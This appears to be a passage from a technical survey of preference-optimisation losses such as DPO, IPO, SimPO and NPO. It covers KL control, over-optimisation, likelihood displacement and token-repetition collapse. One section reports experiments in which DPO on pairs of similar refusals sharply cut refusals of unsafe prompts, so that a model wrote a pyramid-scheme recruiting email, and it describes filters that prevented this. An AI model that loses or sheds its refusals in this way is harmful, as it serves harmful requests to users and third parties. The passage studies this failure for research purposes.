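A reward error as small as one hundredth of a point therefore doesn't limit how far the model can be from the reference. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. Both proofs show that a model can be accurate on the reference's own answers and still be far from the reference, but they don't show that training will end at such a model.

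Real language models give almost every text some probability, so the infinity is an idealisation, but another construction in the same paper doesn't need zero probabilities. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, and the implicit reward overrates it by 10 points but is exact for everything else. The root-mean-square error over the reference's answers is only 0.1. But at β = 0.1, the 10 extra points multiply the answer's probability by e¹⁰⁰ before rescaling, so the trained model gives practically no other answer. The reverse KL is then about 9 nats and, if the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forward KL is over 80. A dataset with a few thousand answers to the prompt might not contain the overrated one.

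Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient. If it holds, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective value by at most an amount proportional to C · √ε. This guarantee is nearly useless for real text because C can be enormous. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token answer an average log-probability of −1, the answer's probability is about one in 10⁴³, so covering a model that always gives this answer requires a C of about 10⁴³.

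Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage from its data. If the reward model's scores never exceed R in absolute value, the reverse KL of the RLHF optimum is at most 2R/β, because the KL penalty at the optimum cannot exceed the gain in expected reward over the reference, which is at most 2R. The data then have to cover only models within that distance of the reference. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is realistic. The limit is loose, though. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20 nats, which does not rule out the nonsense model, only 13.6 nats from the reference. Even within the limit, single answers can become vastly more likely than they were in the reference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL is too weak a penalty wherever coverage is poor, and replaces it with one based on the chi-squared divergence.

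### Measuring KL on the model's own answers

Song and colleagues conclude from their theorem that training can control the reverse KL only by sampling the trained model's answers, because the reverse KL is an average over those answers. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds this sampling to DPO. At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of pairs and samples the current model's answers to prompts from the dataset. It then computes the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each new answer and adjusts the model to make answers with a high log-ratio less likely. A coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty. HyPO needs neither labels for the new answers nor a reward model.

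In the refusal example, a nonsense answer from the nonsense model would have a log-ratio of 13.8. HyPO would penalise this answer if it were sampled, even though no preference pair contains it. However, HyPO penalises only sampled answers, so one that the model gives once in 100,000 samples will usually go unpenalised until it becomes more common.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs for each setting:

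| Model | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

After one pass through the data with β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the two DPO models had KL divergences of 45 and 69 nats from their references. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger model's divergence averaged at least 1.3 nats per token. HyPO reduced the KL by 40 and 29 percent and also improved the summaries, so the extra distance was evidently not needed for quality. In a five-pass run, HyPO also kept the 2.8B model closer to its reference than DPO did.

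A chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. However, HyPO also penalised long answers in this experiment, and both methods trained only the last four layers of the network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Sampling also made HyPO slower, with one pass through the chat data taking 18 hours compared with 3 for DPO. HyPO's summaries won less often than PPO's. None of these experiments measured refusals.

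### Over-optimisation in the experiments of 2024

Song and colleagues' table shows how far DPO moved, but not at what distance the extra movement began to do harm. Research on RLHF had already studied that question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold-standard score. For reinforcement learning they described the relation as

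score = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. With positive a and b, the score rises until log d = a/b − 1 and then falls.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in offline losses. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC applies a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), to the same margin. For each loss they tried seven values of β, training for one pass through 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset. They measured quality by the win rate in these comparisons, since the offline losses involve no separate reward model.

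For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as KL grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall, but not this formula in particular. The smallest model reached much higher KL than the others at the same β and started to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9B model trained with IPO deteriorated little or not at all.

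The best models often appeared early. In runs with a wide KL budget (a small β), the 6.9B models did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. (One appendix caption links the early peak to a low KL budget instead, which fits the other results less well.) A quarter of the data is about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first 150. Training these models for a full pass, as is common, would have made them worse than stopping early.

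IPO's better results agree with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument about infinite margins. But SLiC deteriorated about as much as DPO, even though its gradient disappears once the margin reaches 1, so a finite limit on the margin is not enough by itself to prevent deterioration. Comparing KL across losses at the same β is somewhat arbitrary, since the same β implies a different target in each loss.

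Rafailov and colleagues found similar humps for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to summarisation or the Pythia models. Still, all these models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the larger Pythia models held up better than the smaller ones. The experiments show that a loss derived from a KL-penalised objective can drive a model past its best point within one pass through the training data. They don't reliably indicate where that point lies for a current model, and a general win rate does not show whether the decline involved refusals, repetition or something else.

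### Why many runs stay near the reference anyway

DPO usually produces working models even though its loss permits such large departures, partly because developers stop training early. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and about 720 updates. Their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients so that a typical step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate, which adds up to no more than about 0.0004 per parameter over the whole run. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe early stopping as an additional form of regularisation that can curb overfitting in DPO.

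The shrinking gradient also slows training. With one unanimous pair, independent scores for each answer and plain gradient descent, reaching a margin of 2 takes about three times as many updates as reaching a margin of 1. A margin of 4 takes 21 times as many as a margin of 1, and a margin of 8 takes about 1,100 times as many. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity, but every run ends at a finite margin. Optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam reduce this slowdown because they scale the steps back up when all gradients shrink together.

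This also explains how β can matter in practice even where it doesn't affect the minimum. With a small β, a pair's weight fades only after a much larger change in the odds, so the updates stay near full strength for longer. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL clearly depended on β for all three losses. A KL penalty would produce that dependence, but so can a fading gradient in a run of limited length.

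How the model's parameters connect its answers determines where the probability goes in the meantime. If the three answers in the refusal example had independent scores, gradient descent would raise the refusal's score, lower compliance's by the same amount and leave the nonsense answer's score unchanged. When the odds of refusal over compliance reached 1,000, the model would refuse 99.9 percent of the time, and the probability of nonsense would have fallen to about 7 in 100 million. Training from the reference would therefore not lead to the nonsense model, even though that model has the same loss.

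Changing a neural network to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Suppose a single shared feature has the value 0 for compliance, 0.5 for a refusal and 1 for some unseen answer, and the reference gives each answer a probability of one third. DPO can favour the refusal over compliance only by increasing the weight of that feature, which favours the unseen answer even more. Once the refusal is 90 times as likely as compliance, the unseen answer has a probability of 98.9 percent, and the refusal has fallen from 33 to 1.1 percent. This is useful generalisation if the unseen answer is a better refusal, but the model has collapsed if it is an endless apology.

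In experiments, preference losses have moved probability both to good answers outside the training data and to arbitrary ones. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and trained on pairs from only 50 of them. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the data and raised that of the best answer, which was not in the data. This worked because the 50 answers covered all 16 features, which is a much weaker requirement than covering all 100 answers. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were in neither the demonstrations nor the pair. Repeated DPO runs spread this probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.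 Pretrained language models probably generalise much better than this network, but any protection this gives comes from pretraining and the network's structure, not from the reference term.

None of these influences is a KL constraint. A small learning rate and a short run keep the model near its starting point, whichever model the loss uses as the reference, and even if it uses none, as in SimPO. A limit on training time also allows the same number of updates whether they improve refusals or make nonsensical output more common, and each further pass through the data loosens that limit.

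Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop, and the metrics reported during DPO training are poor signals for this. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the quality of a DPO model's summaries and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking the preference pairs. Developers who stop early therefore have to generate answers from intermediate checkpoints and evaluate them directly. They could also use these answers to estimate the reverse KL, since they already have the reference model.

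## How refusal training can make a model refuse less

In the earlier example of the nonsense model, both answers lost probability to other text while the DPO loss improved. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, as when probability moves from refusals to compliant answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO lowering both probabilities.

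Training can lower the loss without making the preferred answer more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, consider a reference that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The preferred answer's probability can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most, which adds about 0.9 nats to its log-probability. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to widen by 10 nats, so at least nine have to come from making the rejected answer less likely. Once the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, the loss is low almost regardless of what has happened to the preferred one. A long preferred answer starts with a tiny probability and has more room to rise, but the loss doesn't require it to.

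### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues simplified the problem by using one-token answers. Each prompt quoted a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short supervised stage on such answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
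|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

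When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred token, such as the separate token for "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets or the supervised stage. In these experiments, training on a single pair caused displacement even in an 8B model, and displacement also occurred without the supervised stage.

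These figures give the largest fall between any two steps, not the change over the whole run. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 40 percentage points by the fifth step in all eight stable runs, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on variants of "no". In Gemma-2B, "No" finished 84 points above its starting probability in all ten runs, so its fall was temporary. The experiment shows that probability can move to the opposite answer, but not that it stays there. Stopping early can also be risky, since OLMo-1B was much worse at step 5 than at step 100.

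### Why the opposite answer gains

A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token, called the token's unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, and the scores determine the probabilities. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Razin and colleagues show that every other token's score then rises according to how well its vector aligns with this difference.

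Take an invented example with two coordinates, where the first measures denial and the second mildness:

| Token | Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | 80% | 23% |
| Never | (3, −1) | 15% | 0.6% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 5% | 77% |

Subtracting the embedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (−1, 1), or less denial and more mildness. Moving the hidden embedding by this amount lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise by a factor of 7.4, so the loss falls. But "No" expresses less denial than "Never", so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points partly towards "Yes".

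Training also changes the token vectors, which by itself makes "No" more likely and "Never" less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if only those vectors change, training on a single pair of one-token answers can't reduce the preferred token's probability. Displacement in this setting therefore depends on the movement of the hidden embedding. They also measured the difference vectors in the three models. In all six combinations of model and pair they tested, the part at right angles to the preferred token's vector was longer than the part along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16. The larger part could substantially raise the probability of unrelated tokens, although these lengths don't prove that "Yes" lies in that direction.

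### Measuring similarity in longer answers

An answer of many tokens has a hidden embedding for every position. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, of the pair is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score is high when the rejected answer's vectors point in the same direction as the preferred answer's and have a longer sum. Razin and colleagues derived it from an exact formula for how fast the preferred answer's log-probability changes in a simplified model that treats hidden embeddings as free parameters. The formula gives each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2. They set every coefficient to 1 because about 69 percent were positive in the models they checked.

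Roughly speaking, the CHES score predicted displacement well. The team ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability the higher their group's score was, and this held in every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits between a pair's two answers as a warning sign, but that number barely predicted displacement.

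### The refusal experiment

Safety data often contain pairs of very similar answers, because a model that already refuses unsafe prompts will usually refuse in both answers. Razin and colleagues tested this case with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe prompts. They sampled two answers to every prompt from each of two models with some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and when both answers had the same label, a reward model for general quality determined which was preferred.

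Both answers were refusals in over 70 percent of the pairs. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's preferred answer said it couldn't write such an email, and its rejected answer said it couldn't help with a pyramid scheme. Both then offered help with something else.

The team trained each model with DPO for one pass at β = 0.1, on about 370 prompts. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell sharply:

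| Model | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. After training, Llama wrote the email. The training data contained no harmless prompts and, apart from the tie-breaks, rewarded only refusing, so the drop is hard to explain as a trade-off with helpfulness, which is often why refusals fall. The tie-breaks don't explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

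The learning rate probably made the effect larger. The team used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value, and ten times the rate that Rafailov and colleagues used in their 2024 experiments on over-optimisation. At that rate, about a dozen updates were enough to make the model refuse less. IPO gave the same result. With the coefficient used here, its target for the gap was 50 nats, which is very large for two nearly identical refusals.

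### What prevented the drop

Razin and colleagues tried three changes to the training. The first kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing each sum of vectors by the answer's length. Without that division, a long rejected answer tends to raise the score because it adds more terms. The second kept all the pairs and added a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers. The third replaced the pairs with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, whose answers came from many different models. People had labelled one answer in each gold pair a refusal and the other a non-refusal.

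| Training | Gemma: change in preferred answers (nats) | Llama: change in preferred answers (nats) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most clearly |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

All three changes prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the team had tuned that term's weight for the highest refusal rate. Under filtering, the log-probability of the preferred answers still fell by 28 to 46 nats, but the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. A fall in the preferred answers' probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and developers have to check which answers become more likely instead.

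Pairs with two refusals, or with two non-refusals, tended to have high CHES scores. Training on either group alone also lowered refusals, which supports the view that similarity within a pair causes the drop. But 5 percent of 370 pairs is only about 18, and a smaller dataset also means fewer updates, so some of filtering's benefit may come from shorter training. The comparison with the gold pairs is also imperfect, because the team trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate.

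Filtering this strictly also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that the discarded pairs still carry useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one. It then moves the model in the direction these checks indicate, without minimising a loss on the difficult pairs. They report better win rates than existing methods on models including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, but these win rates measure general quality, not refusals.

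### Squeezing and gradient entanglement

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a different cause, the squeezing effect. When training pushes one token down, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and training pushes down the last. After a step of size one, they have 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 percent. The middle token has lost about half its probability, although training never targeted it directly. If it is the preferred token, this looks like displacement.

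Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the preferred token up. In the example, the two pushes together raise its probability from 9 to 21 percent. The objection holds in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, because the upward push always outweighs the squeeze there. In longer answers, though, the two pushes act on different next-token distributions once the texts diverge, so the upward push offsets the squeeze less reliably, and squeezing may still contribute.

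Gradient entanglement is a more general description. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each answer fastest. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

The preferred answer loses probability whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.6 and the rejected answer's falls by 2.4, so the gap between them grows by 1.8. The preferred answer can lose probability only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions.

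This condition holds for any model if the step is small enough, but it doesn't explain why the gradients align or which answers gain probability. The embedding account explains both, using a simplified model. In that model, similar hidden embeddings make the gradients align, and the answers that gain probability are those that match the difference between the two embeddings. The squeezing account instead predicts that probability moves to answers that were already likely. Only the embedding account directly explains how an unlikely answer with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

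Gradients from different prompts can interfere in the same way. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token answers, that a preferred answer usually becomes less likely when it is the rejected answer to another prompt. Balanced safety datasets, which include harmless prompts, contain such conflicts by design. Wording the answers differently may not remove the conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, while unrelated answers hardly changed. These conflicts don't explain the SORRY-Bench result, because every prompt there was unsafe.

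### The reference was in the loss throughout

In the refusal experiment, the reference model refused most of the prompts, so staying near it would have preserved the refusals. DPO subtracted the reference's log-odds for every pair, but the refusals still disappeared. When a pair consists of two similar refusals, those log-odds only compare the two wordings and don't measure how often the reference refused.

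The figures also give a rough estimate of how far the models moved from the reference. The reference generated both answers in each pair, so their average drop in log-probability estimates the forward KL. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 59 nats in Gemma and 48 in Llama, and that of the rejected answers must have fallen further, because the training loss decreased. The forward KL on the training answers was therefore at least about 50 nats, although the log-probabilities of answers outside the training set may have changed less.

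An explicit KL penalty alone might not have prevented the drop in refusals. If nothing else changes, a fall in the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent requires a reverse KL of only about 0.37 nats, which is a penalty of 0.04 reward points at β = 0.1. RLHF has another protection that DPO lacks, since its reward model would also score the new, compliant answers.

Raising β is not a dependable remedy either. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at several values of β and found that a larger β did not reliably keep its benchmark results closer to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues found a clear link between β and measured KL in their 2024 experiments. Both findings can hold because models at the same KL can behave very differently.

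### How general the effect is

Razin and colleagues point to many successful DPO runs and don't claim that DPO always weakens refusals. The successes include general instruction-following models, where displacement is probably often benign because many different answers are acceptable. Their theory describes the change at one instant of training, not over a whole run, and leaves out the network's architecture. They note that CHES filtering still needs testing in general instruction-following. The refusal experiment covers two models from 2024 and a few hundred prompts.

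Results on newer models are more mixed. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families, including Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, on general instructions and then ran DPO on a public safety dataset. They plot the probability of the preferred answers only for Gemma-2, where it again fell a great deal. But averaged over all the models, DPO made harmful answers much rarer, though it also increased over-refusal and lowered quality. Displacement can therefore accompany an increase in refusals as well as a decrease.

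The study differs from the SORRY-Bench experiment in the two respects that probably matter most, so it isn't a direct replication. Its models started without safety training, so they had fewer refusals to lose, and its pairs came from an existing dataset instead of the models' own repeated refusals. The contrast fits the explanation based on similar pairs, but we can't tell from it which of the two differences was decisive.

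Training on a model's own answers does not seem to cause the problem by itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO runs in which the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response and the preferred answer was a refusal. Human-written refusals had low probability under the model, and training on them led to excessive refusing and to forgetting of other skills. When the developers used a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself, it learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The two answers in those pairs differed in behaviour, and the refusals used wording the model was already likely to produce, whereas most of the SORRY-Bench pairs differed only in how the refusal was worded.

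## When the text itself breaks down

The models that lost their refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment could still write fluent emails, which a model in generation collapse cannot do. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces one form of this collapse to a change inside the model that barely affects a preference loss.

### A shift shared by both answers

Li and colleagues compared the final hidden embeddings of models before and after preference training. They averaged the change over every position in a set of rejected answers and called the result the common-mode offset. It was nearly the same for different prompts. The offsets of preferred and rejected answers were also similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.83 and 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

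An invented example shows how such a shift can leave a loss unchanged. Suppose that one odd token scores 20 nats below the recorded next token at every position of both answers. Training then adds the same vector to every hidden embedding, which raises the odd token's score by 30 nats without changing the other scores. The odd token now scores 10 nats above the recorded token, so the model almost always produces it, and every recorded token has lost about 10 nats of log-probability. The average log-probability per token has fallen equally in the preferred and rejected answers, so a loss that depends on the difference between these averages stays the same.

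The measured offsets behaved much like this. In four runs that collapsed, adding the trained offset to the base model lowered the average log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

### Good rankings and broken text

The main experiments used a per-token ranking loss, which scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For two answers, it equals SimPO's loss without the target margin γ. The main dataset contained 5,383 lists for a driving assistant, each with four answers ranked by the severity of their physical consequences.

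After 504 training steps, Llama-2-7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5 percent of 600 unseen lists, but 96 percent of the texts it generated were degenerate. Almost all of those repeated "textt", a fragment the base model hardly ever produced.

Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six collapsed within the original training budget, and eight more collapsed within six times that budget. Twelve of these 14 settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini trained for at most three times the original budget.

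The count of 14 includes models in which one token had taken most of the displaced probability but most samples still looked normal. For example, 18 percent of samples from Llama-3.1-8B and 8 percent from Qwen2.5-0.5B were degenerate. Standard repetition counts can miss a collapse that begins after the visible answer ends, so the collapse in these models may be worse than it appears from their samples.

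### Evidence that the offset is the cause

Four interventions support a causal role for the offset:

- Adding only the offset to the base model's hidden embeddings made the collapse token the most likely one at nearly every position of the rejected answers. Adding only the rest of the change, which differs from position to position, rarely did.
- Subtracting the offset before scoring the rejected answers, so that the loss could no longer respond to it, prevented collapse in the main Llama-2 setting.
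- Adding the offset to an untrained base model made the token dominate on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.
- Removing half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model during generation cut degenerate samples from 100 percent to zero on 60 prompts.

The last two show that the offset is enough to cause the repetition and that the repetition depends on the offset. When Li and colleagues removed only the part of the offset that favoured the collapse token, the model collapsed onto a different token, so banning one token would not fix the problem. The repaired Llama-2 model also didn't answer in the required format, which it had never learned.

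An offset alone is harmless. Supervised training on the preferred driving answers also produced one, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. A token can become the top token only if the offset raises its score by more than the base model's top token leads it. Li and colleagues call the ratio of that increase to that lead the dose. Across 510 training snapshots, the collapse token was never the top token at a majority of positions when the median dose was below one. A dose above one is necessary for collapse but not sufficient, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still wrote fairly fluent text.

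### The test of the reference model

To compare losses, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, with three passes over about 15,700 pairs as the standard budget. They added a reference model to the per-token loss and also ran SimPO and ordinary DPO. A public reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the base model:

| Loss | Budget | Demand (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
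|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with reference | 3× | 42 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Demand is the lead per token at which a loss practically stops pushing the preferred answer above the rejected one. Li and colleagues put the stopping point at a margin of 5, where a pair's weight has fallen to about 1 percent of its value at a margin of zero:

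- The per-token loss multiplies the lead per token by β = 0.12, so it stops at 5/0.12, or about 42 nats.
- SimPO used β = 2.5 and γ = 1. Its scaled lead has to exceed γ by 5, so it stops at (5 + 1)/2.5, or 2.4 nats.
- DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens. At β = 0.1 it stops when the preferred answer has gained 5/0.1 = 50 nats on the rejected one. The answers had 182 tokens on average, which makes 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

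The per-token loss therefore keeps pushing until the lead per token is about 150 times DPO's. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO is protected from this collapse by its low demand, not by the reference model. Their comparison shows that a reference is not enough to prevent collapse. This is because the reference only shifts the target by a fixed amount for each pair. Under the reference, two answers to the same prompt probably differ by no more than about a nat per token, which hardly changes a target of 42 nats. A shift of that size might matter for a target of 0.3 nats, but the comparison with and without a reference covered only the high-demand loss.

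Demand also doesn't explain all of the results. With β = 10, the per-token loss has a demand of only 0.5 nats, yet the model's text still degraded. DPO with β as low as 0.0003 has a demand of about 92 nats, but its dose stayed below one. SimPO, with a demand of 2.4 nats, caused collapse when all parameters were trained for three times the budget. Demand measures how long a loss keeps pushing hard, but the damage also depends on the length of training and on how the loss scores an answer.

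Summing log-probabilities over tokens may itself protect DPO from collapse. If every token in both answers loses one nat and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, its total falls by 50 nats more than the rejected answer's. At β = 0.1, the margin then drops by 5, which raises the DPO loss, so training counteracts the shared drop. With per-token averages, the margin would not change. Li and colleagues didn't train on summed scores without a reference, so their experiments don't separate the effect of summing from that of the reference.

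The SimPO rows also show that text can break down without repetition. At the standard budget, almost no samples were degenerate by the usual counts, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model preferred the base model's answer on about nine prompts in ten. Ranking accuracy did not reveal this breakdown. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the reward model tended to prefer a model's answers less often when that model ranked unseen pairs more accurately (a rank correlation of −0.78).

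Monitoring the offset might give an earlier warning. In seven of nine lineages, the collapse token was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this in completed runs, and nobody has yet used it to stop a run in time. The same researchers also prevented single-token collapse in four base models, at up to three times the standard budget, by hiding the offset from the loss and penalising its size or its effect on token scores. In the same test, DPO-Positive and N-DPO, two losses that directly hold up the probability of answers, left about 80 percent of the displaced probability on one token.

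It is uncertain how much of this carries over to safety fine-tuning. Neither dataset consists of harmful requests and refusals, and almost all runs began from base models, whereas safety training usually begins after SFT. Li and colleagues tested only SimPO from an SFT checkpoint. No single token took over in that setting, but the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answers fell from 63 percent at the standard budget to 34 percent at three times that budget. Most settings were run once. The main ones were run three times, and all three runs collapsed onto the same token.

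### Where a reference slows the collapse

The best-known evidence for the reference comes from the original DPO paper, where unlikelihood training produced a string of "when"s. Rafailov and colleagues varied the strength of the downward push on rejected texts from 0.05 to 1 in their film-review experiments, but left the method out of their main comparisons on summaries and dialogue because its answers were mostly meaningless. In Li and colleagues' terms, unlikelihood training has unlimited demand, so DPO's fading weight alone could explain the difference.

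Research on unlearning tests a role for the reference more directly. Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A simple method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of those data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent soon destroys a model's general abilities and leaves it producing gibberish, because it keeps pushing the data's probability down strongly even after they have become very unlikely.

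Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer. For an answer y that the model should forget, the loss is

−(2/β) · log σ( −β · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] ),

where the reference is the model before unlearning. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

2 · π(y|x)^β / [π(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β].

At β = 0.1, this weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.54 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10 nats, 0.24 after 20 nats and 0.01 after 50. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

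The reference has more influence in NPO than in DPO. DPO compares two answers, so a fall in probability shared by both cancels out of the loss. NPO's loss contains only one answer, so any fall in that answer's probability relative to the reference reduces its weight and slows further training on it. NPO still never pushes the probability back up. For a logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Each tenfold increase in steps, such as from 1,000 to 10,000, therefore multiplies the distance by about ten under gradient ascent but adds a roughly constant amount under NPO.

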